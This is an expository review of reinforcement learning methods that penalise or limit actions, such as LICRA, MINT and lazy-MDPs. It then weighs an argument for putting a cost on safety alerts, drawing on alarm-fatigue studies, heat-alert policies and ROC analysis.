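Mguni and colleagues designed LICRA, the Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm, to separate choosing whether to act from choosing which action to take. At each step, an acting policy $\pi$ proposes an action and a switching policy $g$ outputs 1 or 0. If $g$ outputs 1, the agent takes the proposed action and incurs its cost. If $g$ outputs 0, the agent takes the null action, which has no cost. The acting policy learns only from steps where its proposed action was taken, while the switching policy learns from every step.

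Any learning algorithm can train either policy. Mguni and colleagues trained the acting policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps using fresh experience. For the switching policy they used either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and rewards some randomness. They named the two versions, LICRA_PPO and LICRA_SAC, after the switching policy's algorithm, and both versions use PPO for the acting policy.

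The theory rests on an intervention operator $\mathcal{M}$, which gives the value of acting immediately. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\mathcal{M}V(s) = \max_{a \neq 0}\Big[R(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action and 0 stands for the null action. The Bellman operator compares this with the value of waiting one step and keeps the larger:

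$$TV(s) = \max\Big\{\mathcal{M}V(s),\ \ R(s,0) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,0)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

For the lorry's warnings at a price of 1 point each, the two values are:

| State | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | −2.28 | −1.28 |
| Closing gap | −4.13 | −11.04 |

The optimal value of a state is never lower than the value of acting immediately, because acting is always allowed. Under Mguni and colleagues' "obstacle condition", the agent should intervene in exactly those states where the two values are equal. In the closing gap, both are −4.13, so the agent warns. On a clear road, the optimal value is −1.28, one point higher than the value of acting, so the agent waits.

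Separating the decision whether to act from the choice of action doesn't change which policy is optimal. Finding the best intervention and then comparing it with the null action gives the same answer as choosing the best item from a single list that includes the null action. An exact planner would gain nothing from the split, so any benefit has to come from making the policy easier to learn.

Mguni and colleagues proved that applying $T$ repeatedly leads to the optimal values, as in ordinary value iteration. A version of Q-learning also converges to these values with probability 1, under standard assumptions. If the agent approximates the values with a weighted sum of fixed features, learning still converges, with an error at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 7.

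One test of the Q-learning version used a six-by-six grid where every move has a 1-point penalty and a wind blows the agent diagonally across the first few squares. The best plan is for the agent to wait two steps while the wind carries it, then jump to the goal in one move. The learning error fell to zero, but the proofs don't extend to the neural networks in the larger experiments. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026), which borrows the obstacle condition, likewise notes that the condition describes the optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that PPO will find it.

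The convergence results also hold for the budgeted version of LICRA, which caps the number of interventions. In a related driving test, the agent used fuel in proportion to how hard it accelerated or braked, and received a large penalty if it ran out. Most baselines learned nothing. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method for enforcing limits on average, matched LICRA in some training runs but was slower and less reliable.

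### What LICRA gains

The main experiments compared LICRA with standard methods on three tasks. Each score is an average over several training runs with different random seeds:

| Task | Seeds | LICRA_PPO | PPO | LICRA_SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 20 | 26.40 | 19.60 | – | – |
| Driving | 5 | 2.63 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 58.84 | 49.77 | 98.03 | 61.20 |

In the portfolio task, the agent can move a tenth of its risky holdings into a safe asset, do the reverse, or do nothing. Each trade costs 1 point, and an episode lasts 75 steps. In the driving task, the agent has to drive at a reasonable speed and avoid other cars, and an acceleration of $a$ between −1 and 1 costs $K + a^2$, where $K$ is fixed. In Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft between two flags, and every action except doing nothing costs 5 points.

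LICRA's largest gain was in the driving task, where it scored eleven times as high as PPO, but the baselines also had the most trouble doing nothing there. Their actions were continuous, so they incurred $K$ at almost every step. Mguni and colleagues suggest that LICRA did well because it could use the null action far more easily. LICRA_PPO is in effect PPO with a learned policy for when to act, and a fairer test would have given the baselines a simple way to do nothing too, such as treating any acceleration below 0.05 as zero. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain required a learned switching policy.

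Mguni and colleagues also write that all algorithms could choose a zero action, but that executing it "produces costs". This contradicts their cost formula and is probably a slip. If the statement is correct, the baselines could not wait without incurring a cost in any of the tasks.

Assuming that it is a slip, the portfolio and Lunar Lander tasks are more informative. Their actions come from a short list that includes doing nothing, so PPO could choose to do nothing as easily as anything else. LICRA_PPO still scored 35% higher than PPO in the portfolio task and 18% higher in Lunar Lander. Part of this advantage may come from how the agents behave before training. An untrained PPO agent with three options does nothing about a third of the time, whereas an untrained switching policy does nothing at least half the time, which helps if most trades lose money.

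The cause of LICRA_SAC's score of 98.03 in Lunar Lander is harder to identify. LICRA_SAC beat plain SAC by 60%, but besides separating whether to act from what to do, it trains the acting policy with PPO instead of SAC. LICRA_PPO scored slightly below plain SAC, so separating the two decisions was not enough by itself to beat a better-suited learning algorithm.

Two further tests help separate the explanations. When Mguni and colleagues set the action cost in Lunar Lander to zero, LICRA_SAC still learned fastest and reached the highest score. Avoiding costs can't explain that, although the change of algorithm might. In the other test, a car had to stop within a target zone on a 500-unit lane. LICRA_PPO had a clear advantage over PPO when the zone was 50 units long. The advantage shrank as the zone grew, but some remained even when the zone covered the whole lane. This fits Mguni and colleagues'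 claim that the split helps most when the agent needs to act in only a few states.

Another LICRA experiment tested which interventions an agent gives up as the cost of acting rises. A car lost speed unless it accelerated, and driving too slowly brought a different penalty in each of three zones. As the fixed cost of accelerating increased, the agent concentrated on keeping up speed in the zone with the highest penalty. Those priorities are right, but a high enough cost still leaves violations with lower penalties uncorrected.

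### Successors to LICRA

The closest successor is MINT, which Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*. Its switching policy can do nothing, intervene with an immediate effect, or intervene with a lasting one. In type 1 diabetes, for example, fast-acting insulin corrects a spike in blood glucose, while long-acting insulin keeps working long after the dose. The state includes the remaining effect of earlier interventions, and MINT chooses the option with the highest value.

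The experiments included a better-matched baseline than LICRA's, a SAC agent with the same information and the same two kinds of intervention but no switching policy. The averages over five seeds were:

| Task | MINT's score | Baseline's score | MINT's interventions | Baseline's interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (return) | 1,650 | 1,676 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Inventory (return) | −219 | −254 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
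| Blood glucose (% of time in range) | 90.9 | 64.7 | 40.0 | 43.8 |

The saving in the robot task comes from the design. Episodes last 1,000 steps and MINT can use only one kind of intervention per step, so a count of 1,000 means that it acted at every step. The inventory result is better evidence of selective action, because MINT placed a quarter fewer orders and still met all the demand. In the glucose task, the two agents intervened about equally often, so the improvement must have come mostly from timing, dose and choice of insulin. That test used one simulated patient and one pattern of meals.

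When Mguni and colleagues limited the robot to 200 interventions, MINT's average return was 196.5 and the baseline's was 29.4. MINT's lead was smaller with budgets of 100 and 50, and none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The baseline's continuous policy couldn't set one of the two kinds of intervention to exactly zero, so it used both whenever it acted and used up its budget twice as fast. The driving task had the same problem, and a simple off switch for each channel might remove much of it.

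The glucose task also shows how a cost can suppress interventions that a patient needs. Two methods that enforced the budget through a cost signal kept glucose in the healthy range only 11% to 12% of the time. They gave too little insulin, and one training run averaged 6.8 interventions in a simulated day of 288 steps. Ordinary PPO, without a cost signal, did almost as badly at 12.6%, and Mguni and colleagues attribute much of the failure to training that was too short for this family of algorithms. But ordinary PPO intervened about 42 times per day, compared with 31 and 27 for the two constrained methods. The cost signal may explain why the constrained methods intervened less, even if it doesn't explain all of their poor results.

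*The Right Solver at the Right Time* applies the obstacle condition to computing, where the agent decides whether to keep running its current method for finding a game's equilibrium or switch to another. *Continuous-time reinforcement learning for optimal switching over multiple regimes* (2025) extends the idea to a system that can run in several modes. The agent knows the cost of each switch but not how the system behaves, and learns how often to switch.

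*A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems* randomises both the time and the size of each intervention to give the agent more varied experience. A controller that intervenes only at a fixed boundary learns little about what would happen if it acted earlier or later. Because random timing includes waiting too long, agents for safety-critical systems should be trained this way in a simulator.

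### Deciding only once

In an optimal stopping problem, the agent decides when to take a single irreversible action, such as selling a house. Impulse control extends this to a sequence of such decisions. A stopping problem needs a reason to stop, often a penalty for waiting, which is the opposite of an action cost.

Early classification of time series is a practical example. A monitoring system receives measurements one at a time and must decide when it has enough data to identify the cause. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Triggering Function for Early Classifiers of Time Series*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make this decision. The agent is called ALERT, though it doesn't necessarily warn anyone. At each step it either waits for another measurement, which adds to a delay cost, or triggers a classification, which ends the episode and adds a further cost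 if the classification is wrong.

On 31 datasets, they compared three hand-written rules with learned agents that received the same information. Misclassifying a case of the rarer class cost 100, and misclassifying one of the more common class cost 1. The delay cost rose exponentially from 1 to 100, and they varied the relative weight of errors and delay. One rule triggers when the expected total cost is lower now than at any later time. With 80% of the weight on errors, this rule beat its learned counterpart on almost 85% of the datasets. A rule based on a weighted sum of confidence and elapsed time performed about as well as its counterpart. As the weight on errors increased, learning gained an advantage over the third rule, which used the most information.

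A version of ALERT that combined the inputs of several rules did best overall, and its lead was significant when errors carried more than half the weight. It generally waited longer than its competitors but made fewer mistakes. Adding random numbers to its inputs made it worse. For a warning system with only one or two informative signals, these results favour a well-designed threshold over a learned policy.

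Early classification is also unusually easy to learn, because waiting doesn't change the measurements. Renault and colleagues could therefore calculate the cost of triggering at every point in a recorded series. Engineers can't do this with recordings of the lorry's warnings, because a warning changes what the driver does next.

### Departing from a default policy

In many systems, something else is in control when the agent doesn't act. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lazy" action that hands the current decision to a default policy, which could be a conventional controller or a human driver. Any other action incurs a fixed penalty $\eta$. An action cost with doing nothing as the default is a special case of this setup.

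The agent's decision depends on what Jacq and colleagues call the lazy-gap:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the default policy, and the action values include penalties the agent will incur later. The gap measures how much better the best action is than leaving this one decision to the default. An optimal agent takes control only where the gap exceeds $\eta$.

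They also proved that above a certain penalty, the agent never takes control. This limit equals the largest lazy-gap when the default policy makes all future decisions. For the lorry, with silence as the default, it is 7.70 points, the penalty at which warnings stopped in the closing gap. A designer can estimate the limit before training any agent by simulating the default policy alone. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee safety. In the 100-step example, the limit is 10, but a penalty of 3 eliminates all the alerts that would have saved 2 points each.

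The useful range of penalties can be narrow, as a small grid task shows. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a treasure, but a nearby apple offered a small reward and ended the episode. With no penalty, the agent usually settled for the apple. With a penalty of 0.03, it left more decisions to a random default policy, and the extra wandering helped it find the treasure. With a penalty of 0.05, it never took control. Jacq and colleagues averaged these results over 100 seeds.

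In Atari games, again with a random default policy, their agents often needed to choose only a small share of the actions. In *Gravitar*, an agent nearly matched the score of a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN) while choosing less than 10% of the actions. In *Zaxxon*, another reached 80% of the DQN score while choosing less than 30%. These results are averages over three seeds. The default policy pressed buttons at random the rest of the time. A random default would be useless on a road, where the method needs a controller that is already safe in ordinary conditions.

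### Learning which actions should be rare

LICRA and lazy-MDPs require the designer to specify the cost. In *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the agent instead learns which actions to use sparingly. The formal problem allows at most $K$ uses of some action, such as firing a missile, in each episode. Ordinary actions, such as moving, are not limited.

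Their method, ASRE, picks an action, makes it rare for a number of episodes and records the score. A high score suggests that the action should be rare. The method combines these scores into a probability $\tilde p(a)$ for each action, which then shapes the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde p(a)\, \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy follows the probabilities, which act like a penalty on unlikely actions. If $\tilde p$ is 0.01 for firing and 0.99 for waiting, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, firing becomes the more likely choice only when its value exceeds that of waiting by about 0.046 points.

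Pang and colleagues tested ASRE on stock trading, simulated football and a five-bullet shooting game, using five seeds for each. During exploration in the trading task, DQN and SAC traded on more than 60% of steps, and ASRE on less than 10%. ASRE scored higher than either in all three tasks, although PPO came close in football. Performance depended heavily on $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 reduced the football score from 0.57 to −0.84, where −1 means failing every time.

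A DQN agent that lost 0.1 points for each use of a scarce action did poorly in all three tasks. Pang and colleagues go too far in concluding that simply adding a negative reward isn't effective, because they report only one penalty, and the right penalty varies widely between tasks.

ASRE can also pick the wrong actions to avoid. In the shooting game and in football, it learned that doing nothing should be rare, which made sense there but would be wrong for a warning system. Because it evaluates actions by average scores, it could easily learn to avoid an emergency action that matters once in a thousand episodes. It also works only with discrete actions.

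### Choosing how long to continue

Another group of methods penalises the agent for reconsidering. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon et al., 2017) applies this to options, which are behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Switching to another option incurs a "deliberation cost" $\eta$, while continuing with the current one carries no penalty. The agent therefore learns to keep its current option unless an alternative is better by more than $\eta$.

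If an option continues at each step with probability $\kappa$, the average deliberation cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, that is about $0.11\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for an agent that decides at every step. The deliberation cost is meant to save computation. The agent keeps acting between decisions, so the cost won't reduce wear on an actuator or the number of alerts a driver hears.

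*TempoRL* (2021) has the agent choose both an action and how many steps to repeat it for. In a grid task with a cliff, an agent that could repeat an action for up to seven steps needed only four decisions to reach the goal. Here too, fewer decisions don't mean fewer interventions, because the agent still acts at every step.

Networked control, where each update uses sensing, computing and radio capacity, has a longer tradition of deciding when to act. In event-triggered control, a device monitors the system and sends an update when some condition holds. In self-triggered control, the controller sets the time of the next update at each update, so the system doesn't need to be monitored in between.

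In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both a control input and how long to hold it. They rewarded longer intervals instead of penalizing each update. A safety filter predicted the next state and, if that state looked dangerous, replaced the agent's choice with a conventional controller's input and the shortest interval. On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simple quadrotor drone, the learned intervals averaged 1.45 to 3.51 times those of a classical self-triggered controller. For the quadrotor, the average interval was 0.281 seconds, compared with 0.080 for the classical controller.

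The timing of the updates mattered more than their number. The learned policy updated often when the system was close to instability and less often when it was near balance. A conventional controller that updated at fixed intervals, equal to the learned policy's average interval, lost control of all three systems within about 2.4 seconds.

Longer intervals also allowed the system to stray further. By Haroon and colleagues' measure, the pendulum's deviation from upright over an episode was 0.605, against 0.026 under the classical controller. Every episode still ran its full 50 seconds, but a pendulum has more room for error than a vehicle in traffic. An agent that takes the null action can respond to a new danger at the next step, whereas a self-triggered agent is committed to its last input until the interval ends. Haroon and colleagues capped the interval at 0.4 seconds or less, which limits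 how long the agent can miss a sudden change.

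## The argument for putting a cost on alerts

An alert burns no fuel and wears out no actuator, so the case for charging for it rests on what it does to the person who receives it. The argument has four premises:

1. An alert takes attention, and it may trigger a manoeuvre that has risks of its own.
2. People who receive many nuisance alerts respond to real ones less often, or later.
3. A designer who counts only accidents will get a system that alerts whenever this lowers the risk at all.
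4. A cost on alerts corrects this, because the system then waits until the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

Premises 3 and 4 are largely mathematics. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people, and most of the measurements come from hospitals.

### Premise 1: alerts have costs of their own

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two busier departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. About 85% of the alarms were technical, and something as minor as a loose electrode can set one off. In interviews, staff described constant interruptions, and several worried about patients who heard the beeping without knowing what it meant.

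Attention is hard to convert into points, but the risks of a manoeuvre are easier to convert because they are measured in the same units as the harm that the alert prevents. Suppose one clear-road warning in 10,000 makes the lorry's driver brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits the lorry, which loses 100 points. Each warning then loses 0.01 points on average. That outweighs the 0.0017-point benefit of a more attentive driver, so the system stays silent on a clear road. This expected loss is a safety cost, since it depends on the outcome. A designer who can estimate it should put it in the model and use the action cost only for what the model leaves out.

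Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, designed alerts for two aircraft passing each other. Their reward function gives separate values to a successful alert, an unnecessary alert and a correct decision to stay silent. They also tested a penalty for changing the guidance after the first alert, to stop the system from switching its instructions too often.

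### Premise 2: nuisance alerts weaken the response to real ones

Hospital researchers have tried to measure alarm fatigue, which is similar to the loss of trust that Katz and colleagues warn of among pilots.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. By that test, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care were nonactionable, as were 99.0% of those on a general ward. They then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. A statistical model of the response times, in minutes, gave these results:

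| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. On the ward, the median response was faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The slowdown there came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took more than 57.6 minutes after 80 or more alarms and more than 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30. Some of the slowdown may also reflect good judgement, since a nurse who knows that one child's sensor keeps slipping has a reason to finish another task first.

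Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a larger study by the same group, in which the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Factors that did affect it included how long the nurse had been working, how serious the patient's condition was and how many patients each nurse had.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only two studies that had tested the link, one of which was the 2015 video study. In the other, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. But that study found no association between response time and *false* alarms, which are the kind the premise is about.

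The Swedish data also show a weak effect, at least for high-severity alarms. Staff typically confirmed these within 11 seconds, and it took 128 more alarms an hour to add one second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and 4.8 more alarms an hour were enough to add one second. If the relationship is linear, 48 more alarms an hour would delay the response to a low-severity alarm by ten seconds and to a high-severity one by less than half a second. But Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard.

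A second source of evidence is clinical decision support software, which warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. On these figures, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56, so the fourth reminder does not increase the number acted on.

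Other results in the study fit the premise less well. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time, although a decline would be expected if people simply grow used to an alert. The one clear drop was for a flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Earlier work that Ancker and colleagues cite is also mixed. In one study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but a systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

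Acceptance rates can also mislead, because they can rise without anyone paying more attention. At one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The override rate would have fallen by the same amount if the hospital had retired half of its alerts, all of which pharmacists would have overridden anyway. They would have accepted 7 alerts out of 100 before the change and the same 7 out of 50 after it.

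The most direct test is to remove alarms and see whether responses improve. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a pilot project in a cardiac and transplant intensive care unit, new default settings helped to cut the number of alarms from 64,500 to 49,319. The project surveyed nurses' attitudes and concluded that the new settings and standard in-service training were insufficient. Responses can also improve by other means. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and 46.9% afterwards.

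One explanation for the mixed results is that accuracy matters more than volume. Psychologists have found that people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, which is called probability matching. If one alarm in ten is real, they respond to roughly one in ten. Reliability varies widely between types of alarm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care. A later article, *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, gives the accuracy of the six types they checked, which ranged from 3.3% to 68.7%. If people do match probabilities, removing the least reliable alarms would help much more than removing an equal share of every type.

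Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the frequent use of the term "alarm fatigue" suggests. We cannot derive a numerical penalty per alert from these studies.

### Premise 3: counting only accidents produces constant alerts

The lorry example showed this for a system that optimises a reward. A benefit of 0.0017 points was enough to make it warn constantly.

Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, provide a real example. They modelled how public heat alerts affect hospital admissions among older Americans. On a day in state $s$, the expected rate of admissions is

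$$\rho(s,a) = \lambda(s)\,\big(1 - a\,\tau(s)\big)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if there is an alert and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is the rate without an alert, and $\tau$ is the fraction of admissions that an alert prevents. The model requires $\tau$ to be greater than zero. An alert therefore reduces that day's expected admissions however mild the weather, and an agent that considered only the same day would issue one on all 152 days of the season.

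Human designers rarely pursue only one goal. Winder and Kuchar describe the traditional method as choosing a rule, simulating it and fixing the problems, and they list the rate of unnecessary alerts among the usual measures of performance. The argument's premise applies most strongly when a designer lets an optimiser make the trade-off and leaves alerts out of the reward.

### Premise 4: a cost makes the system wait

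Let $p$ be the probability of harm without an alert, $e$ the fraction of that harm an alert would prevent, and $L$ the loss if the harm occurs. Ignoring later steps, an alert with price $c$ is worthwhile when

$$p\,e\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{e\,L}$$

As the gap to the lorry closes, a warning cuts the probability of a collision from 10% to 2%, so it removes a fraction $e = 0.8$ of the risk. With a penalty of 100 points for a collision and 1 point for a warning, the system warns when the probability of a collision in the next second exceeds 1.25%.

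A Markov decision process also accounts for the value of waiting. A system that stays silent now can still alert a second later, when it has more information. Waiting has a benefit only if alerts have a cost, which the system avoids whenever the danger passes by itself. It must weigh this saving against the harm that a late alert would fail to prevent.

A missed alert can result in a death, which is the obvious objection to putting a cost on alerts. According to the formula, 100 warnings issued just below the 1.25% threshold would prevent one collision. By setting the alert cost at 1, the designer has decided to accept one more collision in order to avoid 100 warnings.

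Every alert threshold implies a rate of exchange between alarms and harm. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which lowering the blood oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Whoever chooses between those two settings is trading alarms against harm, even if nobody writes down the rate. This partly answers critics who may say that a cost on alerts is indefensible because no single number can compare annoyance with death.

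That shows only that some number is unavoidable. A stronger answer is that the cost can represent future collisions rather than annoyance. If every 100 needless alerts make drivers so inattentive that one more collision follows, a cost of 1 reflects each alert's contribution to collisions. This makes the argument depend heavily on premise 2. If needless alerts have little effect on later responses, only a much lower cost is defensible. A designer who would rather not set a cost can instead minimise the number of alerts subject to a limit on accident risk. The solution still has an implicit cost per alert, but the number the public sees is the risk limit.

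### Heat alerts on a budget

Considine and colleagues tested a cap on alerts instead of a cost. Their baseline was the alerts that the US National Weather Service issued between 2006 and 2016. In each county and summer, a learning agent could issue no more alerts than the Weather Service had, so it could do better only by choosing better days.

They estimated the effects of alerts from the weather and hospital records of 761 counties, using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They then trained agents for 30 of those counties on real weather and tested them on three summers held out of the training. The hospital figures scale the results up to the whole Medicare population of 49 million:

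| Policy | Admissions avoided per summer, compared with the Weather Service |
|---|---|
| Four standard learning algorithms | −502 to −301 |
| Random days | −64 |
| The hottest days, chosen with perfect foresight | 113 |
| Every day above a local heat threshold until the budget runs out | 143 |
| Best learned policy, restricted to hot days | 222 |

The standard algorithms did worse than choosing days at random. They struggled to save alerts for later in the summer, although the state included the remaining budget. Forbidding alerts on cooler days, with a threshold tuned for each county, solved most of the problem.

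The gain of 222 admissions is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from −491 to 1,131. The simple threshold rule achieves about two-thirds of that gain without any learning. When Considine and colleagues trained the best method on 2006–2013 and tested it on the next three summers, its advantage was no longer statistically significant. They had also chosen counties where the estimated effect of alerts varied a lot from day to day, which gives a learning agent more to gain from choosing the right days.

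The same estimates suggest that the best policy would avoid about 9,900 admissions compared with issuing no alerts. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from having alerts, and only about 2% from choosing better days for them. The best policy decided at random whether to issue an alert, often with a probability below 50% even when an alert was useful. When the researchers made it always take the more likely action, some counties got no alerts, and the admissions avoided fell to about 800.

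Because every policy had the same cap, the experiment can't show whether fewer alerts would have been better than more. A fixed cap also suits a warming climate poorly, because the number of dangerous days is likely to rise. Considine and colleagues suggest basing the budget on a real expense, such as how many times a city can afford to open its cooling centres. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since reused the problem, again with a hard cap, to test agents built on language models.

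Phone apps that prompt people to exercise raise the same question at lower stakes. One example is HeartSteps, a reinforcement learning algorithm for encouraging physical activity, which *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites. Withholding a reminder to take a walk rarely hurts anyone, so researchers can vary the number of prompts at random and measure how each one affects the response to the next. It would be hard to justify withholding heat alerts or heart alarms at random.

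### A flat price or a model of habituation

If the real harm is that people stop listening, a flat price is a crude substitute for a model of how that happens. The 100-step example, in which an alert saves 10 points at 5 dangerous steps, 2 at 15 middling ones and 0.1 at 80 nearly harmless ones, gives an idea of how crude. Suppose now that each alert makes every alert in the episode 1% less effective:

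| Alerts | Savings without fatigue | Savings with fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 64 |
| 100 | 88 | 0 |

The best policy issues 20 alerts. One more would save less than 0.1 points directly and lose 0.8 through fatigue. An agent that does not account for fatigue but loses 0.8 points for each alert arrives at the same policy.

The right cost per alert depends on the circumstances. With 15 dangerous steps instead of 5 (and 70 nearly harmless ones), needless alerts do more damage because there is more to lose. The best policy then alerts at only 5 of the 15 middling steps and saves 128 points. With the flat cost of 0.8, the agent alerts at all 15 and saves 126. The difference is less than 2%, so the flat cost is a good approximation in this example. It would do worse if fatigue built up during a shift and wore off overnight, because it can't reflect that a needless alert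 would then do more harm in the first hour than in the last minute.

The heat-alert model includes habituation. Its state records how many alerts a county had in the previous 14 days and whether it had one the day before. The data suggested that past alerts make new ones less effective, and the best learned policy issued shorter runs of consecutive alerts than the Weather Service did. But Considine and colleagues believe they had too little data for the agents to learn the full pattern of alert fatigue.

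It isn't clear what history such a model should track. The heat model uses the previous two weeks, and the study of nurses used the previous two hours. In the study of primary care, the relevant factors were the number of reminders in a single visit and how many were repeats. A model that tracks the wrong history could easily do worse than a fixed penalty per alert.

Modelling habituation can also stop the system from warning a driver who is in danger. Suppose the lorry's driver has stopped listening, so a warning now prevents only 8% of collisions instead of 80%. With a penalty of 1 per warning, the threshold for warning rises from a 1.25% chance of a collision to 12.5%. When the gap is closing and the chance is 10%, the system gives no warning, even though the driver is in more danger than before. A safer design would respond to an inattentive driver with a different action, such as a louder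 warning or automatic braking.

Software that learns from past responses has a similar weakness. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the field, describes systems that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppress some accordingly. If a doctor has wrongly ignored a certain warning, such a system may stop showing it.

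### Better detectors and higher thresholds

One objection to putting a cost on alerts is that the effort could go into building a better detector instead, which can reduce both nuisance alerts and missed alerts.

The standard way to compare detectors is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of dangerous situations that trigger an alert against the share of harmless ones that do, as the alert threshold varies. Suppose a detector gives every situation a danger score. The scores of harmless and dangerous situations follow two bell curves of width (standard deviation) 1, whose centres are 2 apart for a basic detector and 3 apart for a sharper one. These are points on their ROC curves:

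| Harmless situations with an alert | Dangerous situations with an alert, basic detector | Dangerous situations with an alert, sharper detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| 6.7% | 69% | 93% |
| 15.9% | 84% | 98% |
| 30.9% | 93% | 99% |

Changing the price moves the system up or down within one column. Improving the detector moves it to the column on the right.

The best point on a curve depends on how common danger is and what the errors cost. If a share $\pi$ of situations is dangerous, an alert is worth $B$ in a dangerous situation, and a nuisance alert costs $c$, the best threshold is where the slope of the curve equals

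$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,c}{\pi\,B}$$

Take 10,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous, and let $B$ be 99 times $c$. The required slope is then 1. With the basic detector, the best threshold gives 1,571 nuisance alerts and 16 missed alerts. Making nuisance alerts about seven times as costly cuts them to 225 but raises missed alerts to 50. Switching to the sharper detector at the original cost instead reduces both, to 661 nuisance alerts and 7 missed alerts.

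The objection is right that a better detector helps more than a higher alert cost, but the designer still has to choose a threshold for the sharper detector. At its best setting, 88% of its alerts are still nuisance alerts, because dangerous situations are so rare. A designer who counted only missed alerts would lower the threshold until the system alerted all the time, however good the detector was.

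The curve also shows how strong the effect in premise 2 must be for a higher threshold to save lives. With the basic detector, reducing the share of harmless situations that trigger an alert from 15.9% to 6.7% also reduces the number of dangerous situations that trigger one from 84 to 69. If people heed 60% of alerts from the noisier system, they must heed at least 73% from the quieter one for it to be as safe. We can't tell from the studies of alarm fatigue whether they would.

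Helping people judge the alarms they already get can also give them better information. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses wore a smartwatch that helped them decide which alarms to attend to first. Their median response time to actionable alarms was 3.27 minutes with the watch and 8.12 minutes without it, and they also responded faster to nonactionable alarms.

Sometimes a system can get better information just by waiting. The oxygen trial's data suggested that a 15-second delay before each alarm would have prevented about as many alarms as the lower limit did. The delay would also have made the monitor slower to detect sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

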